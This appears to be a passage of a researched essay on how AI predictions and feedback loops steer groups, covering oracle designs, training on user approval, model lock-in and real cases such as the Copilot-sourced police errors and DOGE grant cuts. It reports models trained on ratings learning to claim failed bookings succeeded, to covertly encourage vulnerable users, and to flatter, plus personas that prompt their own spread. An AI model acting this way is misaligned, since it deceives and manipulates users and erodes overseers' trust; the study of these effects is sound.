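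Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.3 + 0.5p once the predictor has announced p. The only fixed point, where the forecast matches the true chance, is 0.6. If the predictor is scored by squared error, announcing 0.6 gives an expected error of 0.24. Announcing 1 raises the true chance only to 0.8, so the forecast is off by 20 percentage points, but the expected error falls to 0.20. This happens because the exaggeration makes the event more certain, which lowers the expected error by more than the dishonesty raises it.

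Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 or 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no questions, they find scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

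Some training methods do lead to fixed points or close to them. One is to refit the predictor repeatedly to the latest results, as was done with the newspaper's AI, without rewarding it for anticipating its own effect. But the fixed point isn't necessarily a good one.

Scores can also favor one fixed point over another for reasons unrelated to what people want. In the start-up example, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so predicting failure scores as well as predicting success. If the lower fixed point were 0.05 instead, its expected error would be about 0.048, and predicting failure would score better because failure had become the more predictable outcome. A predictor that training had selected for such scores would be an agent in the sense used here, since it would give its answers because of the outcomes they cause. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent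 this.

### Scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed what they call a counterfactual oracle. It works like this:

1. The oracle answers a question, and a random device decides whether to hide the answer. It does so only rarely.
2. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the oracle.
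3. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore R = I × S, where S is the score and I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it isn't. The oracle can be rewarded only when its answer is hidden and so can't have changed the outcome. Its best strategy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

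Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden. But if investors saw a forecast of 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company made 7.8, and more training did not remove this error. A forecast of 10.5 would have been a fixed point, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

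The design also requires that somebody be able to find out the right answer even when the oracle's answer is hidden. To learn whether a medical treatment works, doctors would sometimes have to test it without having seen the forecast. And if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle will be predicting a world in which they have read the second one's answer. This would be a serious problem for a widely used system. If 400 shop owners each had a counterfactual oracle, and the oracles hid their answers at different times, each oracle would be predicting what happens in a town where people had read the other 399 oracles' answers.

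Some methods get a similar answer without hiding anything from users. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a system that computes its answer in an imagined world where nobody reads it. Maxwell suggests asking for a prediction that assumes people will ignore both it and the predictions of any other very accurate system. One can then ask what would happen if people took a particular action.

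Heitzig objects that all these answers describe a world the reader isn't in. Without a forecast, the start-up in the example has a 40% chance of success. A counterfactual oracle would therefore report 40%, which would discourage the founder and her investors enough to lower the chance to 31%. The forecast would then be wrong about what the founder wanted to know, which was how likely she was to succeed.

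The objection is weaker when people want a warning. A town deciding whether to raise its dyke needs to know the chance of a flood if it does nothing, which is what a counterfactual oracle predicts.

### Leaving the choice to an audited rule

Scientist AI, the oracle design described earlier, separates predicting from choosing. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor treats its own published answer as an intervention, something set from outside, rather than as evidence about the world. Otherwise, a possible answer of 0.9 might count as evidence that the start-up already had strong prospects. An intervention can change only what happens after it. The Predictor then gives a single estimate of the event's probability for each answer the system might publish, and this estimate doesn't have to equal the answer, as it would at a fixed point.

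The program around the Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for an answer q such that

q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of event y in context x, and "do" marks the answer as an intervention. If several answers pass, the Scaffold has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of a specified harm. If none passes, it can publish the one that comes closest.

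For the start-up, the Scaffold would find 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the rule would determine which one the founder sees. This moves the choice out of a neural network, where nobody could inspect it, and gives it to the people who write the rule. They still have a great deal of power. With 1,000 founders, a rule that counted business failure as a harm would lead to about 800 more successes than one that favored the most cautious answer. A Scaffold that picks answers by their predicted effects is also an agent in the sense used here, even if the Predictor inside it is not. Bengio and colleagues accept that the surrounding system may have agency, as long as it is not hidden. Their safety theorem is about dangerous errors in the Predictor, so designers can't use it to decide which future to prefer.

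The method needs good estimates of how people would react to answers that nobody has published. Heitzig lists this as an open question for his own proposal too, since only the published answer is tested against an outcome. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how much a predictor could learn about investors or bank customers from this data.

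### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice among correct answers altogether, but keep its influence. He argues that influence is acceptable because people consult an oracle to have its answer affect what they do. The danger he sees is that a system with several correct answers could choose among them to serve ends of its own. He therefore has the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a mathematical rule.

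It is too weak to require only that the true chance lie inside the oracle's set once the set has been announced. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both pass. They have nothing in common, so there is no smallest set to use by default, and somebody would still have to choose between them. The useless answer "somewhere between 0 and 1" also passes.

Heitzig's stricter condition starts from the fact that a reader may settle on any part of the set and act on that. If f(C′) is the true chance after the reader has acted on a part C′, the full set C has to satisfy

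C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The set must contain exactly the true chances that could result from some reading of it. Several sets may satisfy this, and the oracle reports the smallest, which lies inside all the others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that this smallest set exists.

The oracle can build the set starting from nothing. With no answer, the start-up has a 0.4 chance, so the oracle adds 0.4. If the founder hears 0.4, the chance is 0.31, so the oracle adds 0.31. It then adds the reactions to 0.31 alone and to 0.31 and 0.4 together, and continues in the same way. Heitzig's calculation ends with everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. The set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the process starts at 0.4, below the threshold of 0.8, and moves down.

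An answer with gaps like this would be awkward to use, so Heitzig also considers allowing only unbroken ranges. If the reaction to a range always falls within the reactions to the single values in it, the answer runs from the chance without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For this start-up, that would be 10% to 40%, though the founder doesn't quite meet the condition because uncertainty unsettles her.

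She might still complain that the oracle never mentioned that the chance could be 90%. Heitzig offers a second version that must give a range including every fixed point, here 0.10 to 0.90. This is more even-handed but tells her much less. Heitzig admits that choosing between the versions is a real decision, though designers could make it once for all questions instead of separately for each founder.

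Heitzig assumes that a founder who hears a range reacts to its midpoint, and that a wide range pulls her chance back toward 40%. One can use his formula to calculate how each kind of answer would affect her.

| Answer the founder gets | What determines the answer | Her chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% |
| 40% | What would happen if nobody read it | 31% |
| 10%, 80% or 90% | An audited rule for choosing a fixed point | 10%, 80% or 90% |
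| 10% to 40%, with gaps | Smallest self-consistent set | 22% |
| 10% to 90% | Smallest such set with every fixed point | 41% |

The counterfactual oracle and Heitzig's sets remove the system's discretion, and Scientist AI gives it to people, but none of them removes the influence. The smallest set leaves the oracle no choice, yet it still cuts the founder's chances almost in half. The widest range barely changes her chances, but only because of how Heitzig assumes she reacts to it.

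The only ways to remove the influence are to keep the answer from people or to ask only about things their reaction can't change. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, a low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a short list of safe answers, and people always get to read its choice. They suggest asking it questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

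### When people believe that an AI has predicted them

A prediction may affect people who never learn what it is. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four online studies with 1,305 people, based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox. In the main version, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They learned that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only that box. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

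In the first study, 41% of participants left the dollar behind when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42% to 45% left it with the AI and about 15% with a random device. No AI had predicted anything. Across the two studies, leaving the dollar reduced average earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the supposed prediction was.

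Naito and Shirado suggest that these people treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted, reasoning that if they took only Box B, the AI had probably foreseen it and filled the box. Even on this reasoning, leaving the dollar earns more on average only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the second study put its accuracy at about 62%, and those who left the dollar did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took it. So belief in the AI's accuracy can't be the whole explanation. People who liked taking risks or knew more about AI were more likely to leave the dollar.

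Predictions from human experts have this effect too. The third study asked 303 people to imagine situations with the same structure, such as a job interview and a choice of mobile data coupons. They made the choice that corresponds to leaving the dollar in 10.6% of cases when nobody had predicted their behavior, in 26.7% when an AI had, and in 36.6% when a human expert had. Some said they found a human expert a more acceptable or appropriate source of predictions.

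In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. In the second group, the share who took only Box B fell over the rounds to 30.6%, so the AI's predictions came true more often. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, though much of it could be ordinary learning, since these participants found Box B empty every time. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, even though its predictions never changed. Someone who saw only those figures might conclude that it was getting better at predicting people.

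## How users' behaviour shapes the next model

The earlier sections mostly describe a model that stays the same while people react to it. In practice, developers release a new version every few months, and people's reactions to one version help shape the next. A model whose answers never change can steer people but can't control them. A series of models might control them, though, if each version differs from the last because of what users did.

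Suppose the company behind the shop model has three versions, which answer 90, 100 and 110, and tries each on a few shops every month. The owners rate the advice at the end of each month. They hate turning customers away and don't much mind a full storeroom, so they give the best ratings after months when they had 110 units. So the company releases the version that answers 110.

Then the owners start ordering as far below 100 as the answer is above it, and vice versa. The version that answers 110 now leaves them with 90 units and gets poor ratings, while the one that answers 90 leaves them with 110 and gets good ones. The company switches to the version that answers 90, and the wholesaler still ships 44,000 units. Together, the company and its models control the orders, even though the company wanted only good ratings and each model gave a single fixed answer.

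### Training on approval

In this example, the company chooses between finished versions once a month. During training, an algorithm makes a similar choice thousands of times, strengthening whatever scored well. Either kind of selection can favour answers because of their effect on users, even if nobody intends it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a program that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. The program can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience into people who are easier to predict. Many learning programs never find the second method, because they learn only from each prediction's immediate score. The paper investigates what would lead them to find it.

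The researchers tested this with a game in which a program chooses, in each round, whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from the current round's score should never cooperate, and programs with ordinary training almost never did. The researchers then trained groups of these programs side by side, and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though the scoring hadn't changed and each program still learned only from the current round. This happened because a program that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it is already collecting the benefit when the researchers compare it with the others.

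A company that tries several versions of a chatbot on its users and keeps the most popular one does something similar. Consequence-invariant training rules out this practice. Even without such comparisons, short-sighted training doesn't guarantee that a model won't learn to steer its users. One standard learning method settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site where seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less. When they replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best, accuracy rose faster, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, the copying led to extra change only above 60% accuracy, so weak recommenders didn't exploit their influence. The researchers had built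 that influence into the site, so the experiment can't show how much real recommenders change people.

Chatbot developers can also train directly on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and had other language models play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the new version for the next batch.

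In one task, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. They gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was claiming that the booking had succeeded or suggesting that the user might not want to travel after all. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove conversations with harmful behaviour from the training data. This stopped the model from learning to lie, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. Because users dislike hearing that a booking has failed, training on their approval led the model to push all of them away from their trips.

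In another task, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some of them rewarded the model for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity no longer detected any difference from the original model. The encouragement seriously harmed a few users, but it pushed each of them towards something they already wanted, so it would not necessarily move a whole group in one direction.

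The task closest to steering was one in which users asked whether to do something risky for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made more users go ahead. Training therefore rewarded answers for what people did after reading them. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and all their users were simulated, so the results show what training could do if some real users gave ratings like these. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the individual paid raters whose judgments developers use in training. It can't tailor its behaviour to one rater's weaknesses, but it can learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share, which matter more for the direction a group takes.

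A milder version of this happened to real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, but it didn't establish how much each change contributed.

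Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it, so the company launched it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the problem, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can rate a flattering answer in seconds and regret acting on it months later, so the next model may learn only from the rating.

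People also broke this loop quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the next regular one might not have come for a couple of months.

### Training on text that models helped to write

Users also shape later models without rating anything. They put a model's answers into emails, reports and web pages, and developers may use some of this text to train a later model. Only the answers people thought worth keeping or posting reach the new model this way. The whole process can take a year or more.

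Copying of this kind doesn't keep an outcome at a target. Suppose each new shop model learns its answer from what the owners ordered last time, and contrary owners order 90 when the model answers 110 and 110 when it answers 90. Successive models then alternate between the two answers, and the total swings up and down. The company that selected for good ratings kept the total at 44,000.

If the owners give each answer a weight of 0.4 and keep starting from the correct figure of 100, copying even removes the error. An answer of 110 leads to orders of 104, the next model answers 104, and the orders fall to 101.6. But if the quirk that produced the original error adds ten units every time somebody trains a new model, the surplus x in each owner's order settles where

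x = 0.4(x + 10),

which is about 6.7 units. A single model with the same quirk would cause a surplus of 4.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how an error could persist without any such quirk. In its theory, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate the same number. Every round, each person takes a new measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate, while the AI combines everyone's estimates and shares the result. Each estimate comes with a degree of confidence, which the recipient discounts. The AI multiplies each person's confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂.

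The trouble is that the AI's estimate already contains what each person told it, and they treat it as independent evidence. So they count their own earlier guesses again, report the result to the AI, and hear it back once more. Each trip to the AI and back multiplies the confidence behind an old guess by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this value is above 1, old guesses gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 400 owners and both discounts at 0.06, the value is 1.44, so after ten trips an early guess has about 38 times its original weight. Chance errors in the early rounds determine where the group ends up, but a model that began with a confident answer of 110 would push the group towards 110.

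The result depends on how much the AI trusts a large group of users. If it trusted all of them together only as much as one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the group could lock in a false belief only if λ₂ were above 1, meaning that people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows, so a large group doesn't automatically cross the threshold. They also leave out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

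In one simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people who consulted an authority, another copy that could see all their opinions. Over 200 rounds on each of four contested topics, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. The simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no outside evidence, so real people might be harder to persuade.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of this loop in about 838,000 real conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT models. Over a year, the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. At each of the three version changes they could test, the trend in variety turned downwards. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences, all six of their measures indicated less variety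 after an update, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

They say they aren't certain why variety fell. A new version may attract different requests, for instance, and people can discuss fewer topics without changing their beliefs. The fall in variety is therefore weak evidence that models are narrowing what people write about, and weaker evidence that models do this by learning from earlier users.

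In the network theory by Acemoglu and colleagues, it also matters how quickly the AI learns from people. Fast updating is a problem because the AI closely follows beliefs that it has just influenced and that people have already reinforced among their friends. Slower updating makes it respond to a longer history. Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single AI with two specialized ones, each trained only on the group that has first-hand knowledge of its topic. The specialized AIs improve the consensus on both topics, and replacing them with a single AI makes it worse on at least one. The theory assumes that people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero instead of staying out of the discussion. This pulls down the average and makes the result more likely.

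### When people stop adding knowledge

People who rely on a model may also write less that others can learn from. Activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and the evidence suggests this is because people ask AI instead. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) cite this finding in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* and develop a theory of where it might lead.

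In their theory, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Details of the case are useless without the general knowledge. When people make an effort to learn about their own case, they also add a little to the shared general knowledge. An AI that gives good advice about the particular case makes this effort less worthwhile, so people make less of an effort. Each person's decision is better at first, but the shared general knowledge shrinks.

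The stock X is the precision of what people know about a slowly changing world. If E is what people's effort adds in one period and Σ² measures how much the world changes, the next period's stock is

X_next = 1 / (1/(X + E) + Σ²).

For example, with Σ² at 0.05 and E at 10, the stock stays at 10. If E drops to 5 and remains there, the stock settles at about 7.8. But people gain less from studying their own case when they have less general knowledge to apply to it, so effort may fall again and lower the stock further.

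Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond. If a 1% fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by less than about 4%, more accurate AI lowers the stock without destroying it. If effort falls by more than that, a small enough stock will dwindle to nothing, and if the AI is above a certain accuracy, a stock of any size will. Acemoglu and colleagues think effort is less responsive in fields such as medicine, where professional standards require years of training. They also find that more accurate advice helps people up to a point and harms them beyond it, and suggest making the advice less precise to preserve the incentive to learn.

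In the basic version of the theory, the AI never learns from people, and its advice on particular cases stays equally accurate while general knowledge disappears. That is hard to believe of a system trained on human writing, though if its advice got worse, people would also have a reason to start learning again. When Acemoglu and colleagues let the AI generate some general knowledge itself, the stock of general knowledge can still fall to a low level but not to zero. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the generations in the theory are identical and never overlap, and argues that adding an older generation would change the theory's main results about stability.

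None of this gives the group a direction by itself, but it does make a shared bias harder to correct. An owner who no longer keeps sales records can't discover that 110 is ten too many, and training the next model on data from that owner can't correct the error.

### Prompts and personas that users copy

Some users pass on a chatbot's words because they like them. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published by Adele Lopez in September 2025, describes "Spiral Personas", chatbot characters that talked in mystical language about spirals and their own awakening. Users and their chatbots wrote short prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, to bring out the same sort of character in other conversations. Lopez traced nearly all these personas to ChatGPT, probably to GPT-4o, but users also carried them to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

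Users do the selecting here, and a round of selection can take as little as a few minutes. Suppose two prompts have 100 users each, and one happens to include a line about sharing it. If that prompt gains 10% more users every week and the other loses 10%, after 20 weeks the prompt with the line will have about 670 users and the other about 12. The line spreads whether or not the chatbot that wrote it had a goal.

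Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that there were between 2,000 and some tens of thousands in all, though she said she was not very good at this sort of data collection. Even 50,000 cases would be only one for every 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. It is unclear whether models have learned the personas from users' posts. One commenter under her article pointed out that this was the step that would let a persona evolve from one model to the next, and that outsiders know too little about the training to judge. The sycophantic update can't have produced the first personas, since Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that Lopez dates them to before its release, perhaps to when ChatGPT began remembering earlier chats.

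The word "parasitic" is also open to dispute. Another commenter suggested that many users believed they were helping vulnerable conscious beings, which would be misguided altruism. Lopez replied that she used the word only where a user came to harm, and that a host's good intentions don't stop something from being a parasite. She also thought many users were partly motivated by a sense of importance the chatbot had encouraged. That may be true of some, but people with generous or religious motives have long spread texts they found moving.

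Users can also help to select a whole model. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT but brought it back in August 2025 after users asked for it. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls their campaign the Keep4o movement. There seems to be no reliable count of participants. A model that makes people fond of it will have more defenders when its maker wants to retire it, so a model with a warm manner can outlast a colder one. But customers often complain when a company withdraws something they like, and these customers may simply have preferred GPT-4o's style or found it useful. Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* reports that OpenAI has since retired the model, so the campaign's success was also temporary.

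### Selection without intention

One could argue that selection makes these systems agents even though nobody intends it to. The company and its shop models together count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because they adapt to their effects on people. A population of prompts arguably does too, because if users grew tired of spirals, they would copy prompts with other imagery, and those would replace the spiral ones. Lopez was increasingly convinced that words like "trying" and "hopes" apply to the personas, though she saw room for doubt.

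The best reply is that adapting to results requires much less than agency in the usual sense. Selection works only on variants that already exist, and only after people have reacted to them, so it can't anticipate obstacles. The wholesaler's paid adviser would change the recommendation on learning that the owners planned to disobey it, but the company's ratings change only after a bad month. An agent that wanted approval might have flattered people less once OpenAI's staff began to worry. The sycophantic GPT-4o kept flattering them as before, and OpenAI removed it within days.

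This is a good reason to fear selection less than a clever agent with the same target. The difference helps the shop owners little, because their orders return to 110 after every update whether or not anything planned it. Still, the company's selection holds only the ratings steady. If the owners began to rate the advice for its politeness, the company would choose the politest version, whether the surplus grew or vanished.

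The reply also becomes weaker if selection produces a model that plans. When Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write out its reasoning before answering, it often described how to manipulate vulnerable users, usually for what it called their own good. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But evolution, like training, has no foresight, and it still produced animals that plan. If training on approval produced a model that deliberately sought approval, the model would itself be an agent, and it could adjust its answers during a conversation instead of at the next update.

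## Recorded cases of groups acting on chatbot answers

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, simulations and mathematics. An experiment can show that an answer changed what people did, because researchers can compare them with people who got a different answer or none. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer what people would have done otherwise from letters, court records, error logs or old word counts. Few recorded cases show both that somebody acted on a chatbot's answer and what they would have done without it. In two of the best documented ones, the people who asked already leaned toward what the answer suggested.

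### A football match that never took place

The English football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham in November 2025. On 16 October the safety advisory group that the city council convenes for big events decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets, as West Midlands Police had recommended. The force had first planned for the fans to come, but changed its mind after looking into the violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

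On 24 October the police gave the group a written report in support of the ban. It stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told Members of Parliament in December that the error came from "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he told them that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to them that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

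The invented match can't have caused the group's original decision, because the group made that decision eight days before the report. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, sets out the dates in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). His team interviewed 20 people and collected about 200 documents. He lists eight inaccuracies in the report, some of which people made without AI. For example, the report put the number of Dutch officers at the Amsterdam match at 5,000. The Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only when talking about a match in Paris. Guildford called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption".

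An earlier letter is better evidence that Copilot made a difference. On 9 October the chair of the advisory group asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" for keeping the fans out, and said the proposal had met some challenge. A senior officer replied the next day with several questionable claims about Amsterdam, including that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was aimed at Muslim communities. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of this information came from an AI search. It also saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam began with a query to Copilot. The Dutch police remembered one person going into the water, a Maccabi supporter whom pro-Palestinian demonstrators had apparently thrown into a canal.

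The chair therefore had some of Copilot's material six days before the decision. The officers who briefed the group on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors, but Cooke thought these would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

On the other hand, the police already wanted to keep the fans out, which is why the chair was asking them for reasons. They also had better grounds for concern, since they had reliable intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to arm themselves before the match, and visiting Legia Warsaw fans had caused serious disorder in 2023. Cooke blames confirmation bias, the habit of accepting evidence that fits what one already believes. If he is right, the officers accepted Copilot's claims because they helped the case for a ban, and might have paid less attention to accurate ones. Without the claims, the letter would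 have been weaker and the challenge to the ban might have gone further, but neither inquiry shows that the group would have voted differently.

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, said the briefing of 24 October had "underpinned" the ban, which seems to conflict with these dates. The other two inquiries used recordings and minutes of the meetings, so their date for the decision is probably right. But the chair had promised a completely fresh look at the matter on 24 October, and the report may have helped keep the ban in place. The IOPC is investigating a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

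In the shop example, 400 people asked the same model. Here, colleagues passed the answers on from whoever did the search to the commanders, then to the advisory group, and finally to Parliament. Most of these people didn't know a chatbot was involved. Guildford hadn't been told when he gave evidence in January. Someone who knows a claim comes from a chatbot can discount it, but the advisory group would have given these claims the weight it normally gave to police intelligence.

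### Humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholars, writers and research institutions. Federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), noting that this was the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history.

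The officials who chose the grants worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk. They were looking for projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. They gave ChatGPT brief descriptions of the grants and asked it to say whether each one related to DEI and briefly explain why. *“The Devil Made Me Do It” Defense Rejected*, an account of the ruling on the law blog SDNY Blog, quotes McMahon's finding that there was no "meaningful review" of whether ChatGPT's explanations made sense.

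DOGE did not define DEI for ChatGPT, as Meryl Kornfield of *The Washington Post* reported in *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. The officials chose the category, but how ChatGPT interpreted it determined the answers in doubtful cases. ChatGPT flagged a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's heating, ventilation and air conditioning, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*.

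A shared bias can have a large effect in a task like this. If 30 people had each read some of the descriptions, some would have interpreted "relates to DEI" strictly and others loosely, and the decision on the air conditioning would have depended on who read about it. When one model reads all the descriptions, a loose interpretation affects every grant. The question was also leading, since almost any project in the humanities relates to some group of people.

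The government argued in court that if anybody had discriminated against certain viewpoints, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", and that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. This settles who was responsible, but ChatGPT's answers can still explain why the list looked the way it did.

DOGE's officials would almost certainly have cancelled many grants without a chatbot. *ChatGPT Killed $100 Million in Grants*, an account of the evidence in the newsletter The Preamble, describes how two of them, Fox and Cavanaugh, told the acting head of the agency that made the grants that the White House was pressing them for cuts. Cavanaugh later admitted under oath that he had made this up as a "pressure tactic". When the agency's staff disagreed about a grant, DOGE made the final decision.

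ChatGPT probably influenced which grants the officials cancelled and what reasons they recorded more than how much they cut, but this is hard to establish for any particular grant. An official reading about a museum's air conditioning would be very unlikely to think of DEI without ChatGPT. But DOGE also cut funding for a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labor during the Holocaust, and when lawyers questioned Fox, he defended the decision by saying the film was about marginalized voices. He might have cancelled that grant without ChatGPT, or he might have been defending a label he had not thought about before.

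Ruling on a lawsuit, Judge McMahon declared the cancellations "without legal effect", according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* by ACLS, one of the plaintiffs. The ruling came 13 months after the cancellations.

### A feature that ChatGPT invented

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play back and edit. Its co-founder, Adrian Holovaty, monitors the images that the software fails to read. In 2025 he began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations among them (Holovaty, 2025, *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*). The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written in ordinary keyboard characters. Soundslice couldn't read this tablature, but ChatGPT had been telling people that it could.

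Holovaty told reporters that 5 to 10 of these images arrived every day for a month or two, according to PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development*. That is about 150 to 600 uploads. The company built the feature, though it could have posted a notice saying that ChatGPT was wrong.

In this small case, many people independently got the same false answer from ChatGPT and acted on it in the same way. Their uploads then changed the plans of someone who had not asked ChatGPT anything. The evidence that the answer caused this change is unusually good, because the person who made the decision has explained it publicly and the users uploaded screenshots of the conversations that had misled them. The police and DOGE were looking for support for something they already wanted to do, whereas Holovaty's company had no such plan until the screenshots arrived.

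The false answer has also become true, because people acted as though it was right and this led the company to add the feature. If ChatGPT had sent them to a different website, a different company would have received the strange uploads.

404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* calls this "gaslight driven development". Gaslighting means deliberately making people doubt what they know, but what happened can be explained without any such intent. A program that produces plausible text will sometimes describe a plausible feature that doesn't exist, and reading tablature is a very plausible feature for a music scanner. "Forcing" is also too strong, since Soundslice was free to refuse but found it easier to add the feature users had come for.

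### Voting advice before the Dutch election

A model that gives the same answer to much of an electorate could matter much more than one that sends a few hundred guitarists to a website. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) tested what chatbots recommend to voters.

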